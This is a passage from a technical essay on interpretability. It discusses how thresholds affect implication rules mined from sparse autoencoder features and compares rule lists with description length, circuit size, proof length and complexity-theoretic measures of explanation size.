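Suppose that the 4,000 exceptions to the city rule are exactly the tokens on which a Montreal feature is active. Montreal → city has a confidence of 1, city → English has 0.92, and Montreal → English has 0. A confidence cut of 0.9 keeps the first two rules and removes the third. Anyone who chains the remaining rules will conclude that Montreal activates English, which never happens. The full Luxenburger basis contains enough information to avoid this mistake. It shows that Montreal and English never occur together, and it includes city → Montreal with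 a confidence of 0.08, which the cut also removes.

Adding a "not active" feature for English would help, because Montreal → ¬English has a confidence of 1 and easily passes the 0.1 per cent floor. But such features can greatly enlarge the basis, as the previous section showed, and an exception on fewer than 1,000 tokens would still disappear.

The thresholds may also remove the general rule. In GPT-2 small, distractors occurred in 5 to 25 per cent of the examples with a feature's pattern. If they always silenced the feature and there were no other exceptions, the rule would have a confidence between 0.75 and 0.95. Whether it passed a 0.9 threshold would then depend on how often the distractor occurred in the text.

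### The statistical case for thresholds

Forty successes without a failure are weaker evidence than a confidence of 1 might imply. If the trigger rule failed 7 per cent of the time, the probability of seeing no failure in 40 independent tokens would still be 0.93⁴⁰, or about 5.5 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent level, we can rule out only exception rates above about 7.2 per cent. The trigger rule may therefore be hardly more reliable than the city rule, whose confidence we know to within about a quarter of a percentage point from 50,000 tokens. Ruling out an exception rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 successes in a row. If the 40 tokens come from only a few documents, they aren't independent, and the evidence is weaker still.

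Searching through many rules also turns up accidents. If a conclusion is active on a share q of tokens, regardless of the premise, a premise that occurs n times has a perfect record with probability $q^n$. A dictionary of 65,536 features has about 4.3 billion possible rules with one feature on each side. The table shows how often a premise must occur for the expected number of accidental perfect rules to fall below 0.05, if all 4.3 billion conclusions had the stated frequency:

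| Conclusion active on | Tokens with the premise |
|---|---|
| 0.1% of tokens | 4 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 50% | 37 |
| 90% | 239 |

By this standard, the trigger rule is unlikely to be an accident unless its conclusion is active on more than half of all tokens. If premises can have two features, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ rules, and 40 tokens are still enough to make an accident unlikely for conclusions active on up to about 40 per cent of tokens. A floor of 1,000 tokens is thus much stricter than necessary to exclude accidental associations between most SAE features. A stronger argument for the floor is that it gives a better estimate of the exception rate.

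That estimate can be too optimistic when a search selects rules for having no exceptions. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that trains a decision tree on a network's neuron activations and keeps only the rules with no exceptions in the training data. They give three examples for networks that classify handwritten digits:

| Training images covered | Precision in training | Precision on test images |
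|---|---|---|
| 4,332 | 100% | 100% |
| 917 | 100% | 94.7% |
| 54 | 100% | 80% |

For a rule chosen in advance, 54 successes would limit the exception rate to 5.4 per cent, but this rule failed on 20 per cent of the test images it matched. The rule with 917 images should have failed on at most 0.3 per cent but failed on 5.3 per cent. These are only three rules, and the 20 per cent failure rate probably comes from a handful of test images. Still, the results are a reason to either require high support or check every rule on new data.

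Prophecy tries to prove only the rule with the highest support for each output label, on the grounds that it is the most likely to pass. The rule supported by 54 images describes cases that the network misclassifies. A minimum support of 0.1 per cent of the 60,000 training images, or 60 images, would remove it. Rules about a network's mistakes will often have low support because the mistakes are rare.

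### Filters in published studies

Friedman and colleagues sampled only features that were active in at least 100 of 50,000 sequences. The sequences contain 3.2 million tokens, so a feature could qualify while firing on only 0.003 per cent of them. A trigger that fires on 40 tokens per million would fire about 128 times in this sample, and it would pass if those firings were spread over at least 100 sequences. But the test used only each feature's 100 strongest activations as positive examples, so rules that account for weaker activations could not improve the score. A list that predicts no activations received a precision of 1, by the same convention that gives vacuous rules a confidence of 1.

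The results also depend on the activation threshold, the minimum activation that a rule has to explain. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained SAEs inside networks for tabular data and searched for a simple rule describing the rows that strongly activate each feature. No single threshold gave a rule for every feature, so for each dataset they chose the one that covered the most features. On a dataset of hand gestures, lowering the threshold setting reduced both the number of features with a rule and the share of rows that the rules covered. On a dataset of spam emails, both rose and fell as the setting changed. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), the same group had found that a higher threshold on census data made the rules cover more of their rows but left fewer features with a rule.

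The network uses every active feature to make its predictions, including those without a rule. Even a feature with a rule may remain mostly unexplained. One feature in the census data is strongly active on 978 rows, but its rule, about women aged 18 or younger who work short hours, covers only 236 of those rows.

*BIRDNet* (Dash, 2026) uses mined rules to set the structure of a network that classifies biological samples, and each hidden unit connects only the two features in its rule. Dash requires each feature to be active in 5 to 95 per cent of samples. In an SAE with 40 active features per token, at most 800 features could meet that condition. The rules themselves have no support floor, but each may have exceptions in at most 5 per cent of cases and must have significantly fewer exceptions than independence would predict (p < 10⁻⁶). With 2,000 features, there are about eight million distinct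 tests, so if all the features were independent, the expected number of accidental rules would be at most about eight.

Dash then keeps at most 5,000 rules per layer, ranked by p-value. Four of the six datasets reached this limit in both layers, so the size of their rule lists reflects only the limit. After Dash shuffled which features the rules referred to, the networks predicted as well or better on five of the six datasets, so predictive performance did not show whether the selection was good.

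### One link in five dictionaries

A confidence cut can also give different answers for the same language model. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the main feature for a letter fires when a narrower feature for that letter does. This is the confidence of the rule from the narrower feature to the main one, averaged over letters. They reported it for five of their Gemma-2-2B SAEs, together with the share of the main feature's tokens that start with the letter:

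| SAE | L0 | Confidence | Main feature's tokens with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K, about 4,000 features | 40 | 0.65 | 58% |
| Top-K, about 65,000 features | 40 | 0.41 | 80% |
| Top-K, about 65,000 features | 160 | 0.91 | 42% |
| Top-K, about 65,000 features | 640 | 0.99 | 16% |
| ReLU, about 65,000 features | 187 | 0.65 | 56% |

The link exists in two of the five dictionaries at a threshold of 0.9, and in only one at 0.95. Zhang and colleagues recommend stating L0 with any claim about an SAE's structure, and claims about rules should include it for the same reason.

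High confidence here doesn't necessarily mean a better rule. At an L0 of 640, the main feature for a letter fires on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters, so it will often be active whether or not the narrower one is.

### Rare concepts in SAE training

A rule can only use features that the SAE has learned, and training already favours common concepts. The loss averages reconstruction error over tokens, so a concept that occurs on 40 tokens per million has 1/1,250 of the weight of one that occurs on 50,000. A separate feature for the rare concept would have to remove 1,250 times as much error per token to reduce the loss by the same amount. More data doesn't change this ratio. In a training set of 500 million tokens, the rare concept would occur on 20,000, which is still only 0.004 per cent.

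However, training doesn't set a strict minimum on how often a feature fires. In an SAE with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40, the average feature fires on 0.06 per cent of tokens, so many must fire less often than that. Whether a rare concept gets a feature also depends on how much error leaving it out would cause and on which other concepts could use the dictionary's limited space.

Zhang and colleagues found information in the model's activations that the SAE features largely miss. The features they matched to letters often failed to fire on non-English words, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber" or "men". The linear classifier got the first letter right for 327 such verbs that the main features missed, and another feature supplied the letter for only seven of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute these misses to the language model's weak encoding of the first letter in such words,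 so rarity in the SAE's training data may not be the cause.

The omissions extend beyond unusual words. In ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the features that Zhang and colleagues chose for a letter fired on only 9 to 70 per cent of its tokens, and no other feature covered the rest. Lowering the support threshold wouldn't recover rules about this missing information, because the table has no column for it.

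### Ways to keep rare rules

The support floor can differ between rules. If 40 features are active on each token, a feature that fires at all can imply at most 39 others. The canonical basis combines these implications in a single rule, so 65,536 features give at most 65,536 exact rules with one feature in the premise. One pass through the table is enough to compute them all. It would therefore be practical to keep every such rule that occurs often enough to be unlikely by chance, including the trigger rule, and to apply the 0.1 per cent floor only to rules with longer premises.

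It would miss a trigger that consists of two common features occurring together on 40 tokens. Each token contains 780 pairs of features, so up to 19.5 million pairs could occur at least 40 times in a million tokens. A computer could check them all, but the list would be too long for a person to read.

Another option is to rank rules by lift, which is a rule's confidence divided by the overall frequency of its conclusion. A lift of 1 means that the premise makes no difference, so a rule whose confidence is high only because its conclusion is nearly always active has a lift close to 1. If English is active on 30 per cent of tokens, the city rule has a lift of about 3. If the trigger's conclusion is active on 1 per cent, the trigger rule has a lift of 100 and would rank much higher. But coincidences can also rank high, since two features that fire together on a single token in a million, and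 nowhere else, have a lift of one million. It is best to use lift only on rules that have already passed a significance test.

A lower support floor is more manageable when only one conclusion is of interest. In *Interpretable Data Mining of Follicular Thyroid Cancer Ultrasound Features*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) considered only rules that conclude "malignant". This let them use a floor of ten cases out of 1,673, though they still found well over 100,000 rules. They set the minimum confidence at 0.024, well below the overall malignancy rate of 15.5 per cent, to include signs that make cancer less likely. An equally low threshold would keep a rule such as city → Montreal, and with it the evidence of a systematic exception. To use so many rules, Zhou and colleagues compared pairs that differed by one sign and calculated how much that sign changed the confidence on average. For a language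 model, one could fix a conclusion such as a feature for refusing requests and search for everything that activates or prevents it.

The most direct way to assess a rule with a rare premise is to collect more examples of that premise. With 3,000 trigger tokens and no exceptions, the upper limit on the exception rate would fall from 7 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The examples must be selected only because the trigger is active, since also requiring the conclusion to be strongly active would hide the exceptions. Supports in the enlarged sample would no longer describe ordinary text, but the confidence would still be meaningful if the trigger tokens were typical. Switching off the trigger on the 40 original tokens could also show whether the link is causal there, even if the trigger is rare.

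A rule list should come with an account of what its thresholds removed. For the London table, that account took four entries. For an SAE, the full list of infrequent sets would be far too long. If 10,000 of 65,536 features reached the 0.1 per cent floor, the assumptions behind the earlier two-billion estimate would give more than 49 million entries for pairs alone. It would be much more practical to list the 55,536 features below the floor and report how many rules each threshold removed.

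## Other ways to measure the size of an explanation

The length of a rule list depends on the vocabulary, the sample and any thresholds. Researchers have used at least four other measures of how large or complicated an explanation is, none of which counts implications. These measures can rank the same tables in very different orders.

### Description length

Description length is the number of bits needed to state an explanation plus the number needed to correct its errors. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) calls the first part complexity and the second faithfulness. Researchers can run a model as often as they like and measure the errors directly, so the paper proposes setting a limit on the errors and then minimising complexity.

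Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the idea to SAEs. If an SAE has D features, of which L0 are active on a token, and each activation takes B bits, the token needs at most about

$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

bits, because it takes log₂ D bits to name each active feature. An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per activation needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits, though this loses nothing, while the SAE captures only 93 per cent of the variance.

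The other extreme is a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible 128-token sequence, so that L0 is 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for it, but they seem to have multiplied two terms that the formula adds. The correct figure is about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE needs.

These figures exclude the dictionary itself. At 7 bits per number, the SAE's dictionary takes 134 million bits to store, and using it saves that many bits after about 34,000 tokens. The dictionary of sequences would have more than 10⁶⁰¹ entries and could never save as many bits as it takes to store.

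An implication can shorten a description. Suppose that 20 per cent of inputs activate an animal feature and half of those also activate a bird feature. Encoding the two features separately takes 1.19 bits per input. With the rule bird → animal, we need to encode the bird feature only when the animal feature is active, which reduces the total to 0.92 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this with an SAE that has one feature for birds and another for all other animals, as happens with absorption. This SAE has a lower L0 but takes 0.94 bits.

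By the same reasoning, most vacuous rules are not worth stating. In the earlier estimate for Gemma-2-2B, 40 of 65,536 features were active on each of 168,964 tokens. If two features of average frequency never fire together, knowing this saves about 0.09 bits over the whole table, but naming the pair takes 31 bits. So the shortest description would leave out nearly all of the two billion rules about such pairs, even without a support threshold.

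Any particular encoding gives only an upper bound on the shortest possible description. The measure's main weakness is that it depends on the language of the explanation. Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity is partly subjective, because it depends on the reader's goals, prior knowledge and computing power. A short description can also be unreadable, like a compressed file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that people can understand each feature separately. In their test on handwritten digits, the SAE with the shortest description learned features that resembled pen strokes, while sparser SAEs with the same reconstruction error learned features that resembled whole digits.

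### Circuit size

A circuit is a part of a network that can perform a task while everything else stays frozen at fixed activations. Its size is usually the number of its connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* measured this on 20 simple Python tasks by removing as much of each model as possible while keeping the loss at a set level. Models trained with most of their weights at zero had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has nine connections.

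The size of a circuit found in this way is an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit for that task. Unlike a rule list, the circuit comes with a causal test, in which deleting its few nodes severely damaged performance but freezing all the others did not.

But a circuit's size applies to only one task, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also points out. Of the 41 connections between the string circuit's main components and the rest of the network, 32 play no part in closing strings. The original study calls circuit size "only a proxy" for interpretability, and its researchers spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted by hand. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is still difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

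"Smallest" also has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates four of them with a network of six components that compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0, where ⊕ means "one or the other but not both". Combining all six with ⊕ gives $x_2$. A circuit is faithful if it gives $x_2$ on every input.

| Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | Size |
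|---|---|---|
| There is a component whose removal breaks it | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Removing any group of components breaks it | 2, 4 | 2 |
| No faithful circuit is smaller | 1 | 1 |

The last two circuits have no component in common, although both compute the same function as the whole network.

### A million rules, 600 bits and one neuron

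Kuznetsov's table with 60 inputs has a basis of 1,048,576 rules. Writing them out takes about 118 million bits, at 5.4 bits for each mention of a feature. Writing out the table takes 2,460 bits, one for each cell. Only 100 cells are blank, so about 600 bits are enough to specify which ones.

The circuit for $m_0$ can be simpler than the 21-gate one described earlier. In the table, exactly 39 of the 40 paired features are active when $m_0$ is active, and exactly 38 are active when it is inactive. A single neuron with 40 connections that adds up the paired features and fires when the total exceeds 38 therefore predicts $m_0$ on all 60 inputs. No circuit can have fewer connections, because for each paired feature, the table contains two inputs that differ only in that feature and in $m_0$.

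In another table of the same dimensions, each of 41 inputs has a different feature off and all the others on. On the remaining 19 inputs, $m_0$ is on and a coin toss decides each of the other 40 features. The first 41 inputs alone make every set of features closed, so the basis is empty. Describing just the coin tosses takes 760 bits on average, whatever the encoding. $m_0$ is off only when all the other features are on, so its smallest circuit is again one neuron with 40 connections.

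| | Kuznetsov's table | Table with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the canonical basis | 1,048,576 | 0 |
| Bits needed to describe the table | about 600 | at least 760 |
| Connections in the smallest circuit for $m_0$ | 40 | 40 |

Kuznetsov's table is far more complex by number of rules and simpler by description length, and circuit size gives a tie.

### Proof length

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge an explanation by how much it shortens a proof that the model performs well. Running the model on every possible input always proves its accuracy, but this is slow. Someone who understands the model can write a shorter proof that covers many inputs at once.

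Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible inputs. The models attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Gross and colleagues proved that if such a model is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the original input. Checking the simpler sequences takes far less work. Their shorter proofs replace parts of the model with approximations and assume the resulting errors are as harmful as possible. They measure proof length by the approximate number of arithmetic operations.

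| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also avoid checking every set of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats two scores as measures of an explanation's simplicity and accuracy. The scores trade off against each other, and together they give a guaranteed minimum accuracy over all inputs, which no rule list or description length provides.

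The main weakness is that small errors add up. In these models, a simple approximation of the matrix that controls attention is very accurate. But that matrix is a product of several others, and approximating each one separately makes the proof worthless, because the proof has to cover the case where the errors reinforce one another. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors mostly cancel out in practice.

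Later work has not solved this problem for whole language models. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, extended the method to networks that perform operations from group theory, where a more detailed explanation gave a better bound for the same length of proof. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but uses one set of features for many layers. The error bound at layer l has the form

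$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \text{new error},$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If every layer could double an error, one from the first layer would be 2,048 times as large by the twelfth. The bounds in the study were informative for single MLP layers but not for a full model.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, also worked layer by layer, because automatic verifiers can't yet handle an entire language model. They certified an upper bound on how far an SAE's reconstruction can differ from the model's activations in a region around a sentence and its paraphrases. Retraining an SAE for GPT-2 reduced this bound by about 90 per cent. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would remain among the strongest throughout the region.

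### The difficulty of answering questions

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compare types of model by how hard it is to answer questions about them. The types are decision diagrams (which generalise decision trees), perceptrons (which compare a weighted sum with a threshold) and neural networks with several layers. "Fast" below means in polynomial time.

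| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k input values change the output? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do some k input values settle the output? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Do these particular values settle it? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in missing values give a "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

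A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem probably remains hard even for someone who can solve any NP problem instantly. Answering the third question means checking whether input values imply an output.

These results concern the worst case for a whole type of model. They don't give a size for any particular trained network, which may be much easier to analyse. The ranking also depends on the question, since perceptrons are easier than decision diagrams for the second question and harder for the fourth. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one.

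More recently, *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies a model's behaviour as a whole, and considers which inputs can be removed without ever changing a system's decisions. If every combination of input values is possible, there is exactly one smallest set to keep, but even checking whether a single input can be removed is coNP-complete. For a classifier that reads digits as 16 image blocks, 11 blocks were enough to preserve its predictions on 510 test inputs, but 15 were needed to preserve them on all possible inputs. The size of this kind of explanation therefore depends on the sample, just as the size of a basis does.

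Tolerating some errors makes the problem easier. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, November 2026) gives an algorithm for choosing at most k input features that best predict a classifier's output on average. The algorithm probably comes within ε of the best choice. If each feature has up to c values, its running time is polynomial in the number of features and in $(ck/\varepsilon)^k$. For features with two values and ε = 0.1, $(ck/\varepsilon)^k$ is 216,000 when k is 3 and about 10²³ when k is 10, so the method suits only short explanations.

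The corresponding problem for a single prediction is hard even to approximate, so explaining a model's overall behaviour can be easier than explaining one decision. However, Koriche and Bounia assume that the features vary independently. That assumption fails for SAE features, and an implication between features is a form of dependence.

### The same table from different mechanisms

As in the earlier example of London and Britain, two models can have the same basis but different mechanisms. Suppose that D stands for doctors, M for medicine and F for formal language. In the first model, D activates M, and M activates F. In the second, D activates both M and F directly, which makes it their common cause. If all three features fire on texts about doctors and none fires on other texts, both models have the same basis:

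- D → MF
- M → DF
- F → DM

The rule M → F follows from this list in both cases, but M affects F only in the first model. Switching M off in a text about doctors would switch F off in the first model but leave it on in the second.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability claims need causal evidence to hold in new situations. A correlation fits a direct cause and a common cause equally well. In the second model, M → F could fail as soon as someone tested texts that mention medicine but not doctors. Joshi and colleagues distinguish between what researchers observe, what happens on average when they intervene, and what would have happened to a particular input under a different intervention. They classify SAE features as observational evidence. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that readers could take about half to mean more than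 the methods had shown.

In November 2026, Hu, Jiang and colleagues argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the field lacks general rules for drawing conclusions about mechanisms from intervention results. They separate questions that researchers often treat as one, including whether a model uses the information it represents, whether a component matters, and what that component does.

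One of their examples comes from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing a certain brain region immediately stops the birds from singing properly, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect occurs because silencing the region disrupts other circuits. Language models can compensate for damage too. When researchers disable an attention head, later components sometimes take over. So even if F stays on after M is switched off, M might still normally activate it.

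A defender of implication bases can reply that the table need not contain only ordinary inputs. In the example, one could add a text about doctors with M switched off and another text with M switched on. The canonical bases would then differ:

| Model | Basis after adding the two inputs |
|---|---|
| D activates M, which activates F | M → F, F → M |
| D activates M and F | D → F, F → D |

The misleading rule M → F disappears from the second model's basis, but the rules that start from F remain because nobody has switched F on by itself. Gauderis and colleagues similarly point out that description length measures causal faithfulness if one counts the explanation's errors on inputs with interventions.

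Interventions can also greatly change the size of a basis. In Kuznetsov's table, the circuit of gates and the single neuron agree on all 60 inputs. They disagree when one feature from each of two pairs is off, which can happen in 760 ways with the other paired features left on. The gates keep $m_0$ active on all of these inputs, so adding them leaves all 1,048,576 rules in place. The neuron receives a total of only 38 and switches $m_0$ off each time, so its basis shrinks to 40 rules, one for each set of 39 paired features. The original basis was therefore a fair description of the gates but a very poor one of the neuron.

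The reply has limits because someone has to choose the interventions. Forcing F off while M is on would refute M → F even in the model where M activates F, so a test of a rule must not set the rule's conclusion directly. Features in the same SAE don't affect one another, so the conclusion must also belong to a later layer than the premise. Rules read from weights, like those for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, already have this form.

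The number of tests grows quickly with the number of features in a premise. With 40 active features on each token in the Gemma table, switching them off one at a time would take about 6.8 million runs of the model. Switching off each pair of active features would take about 132 million.
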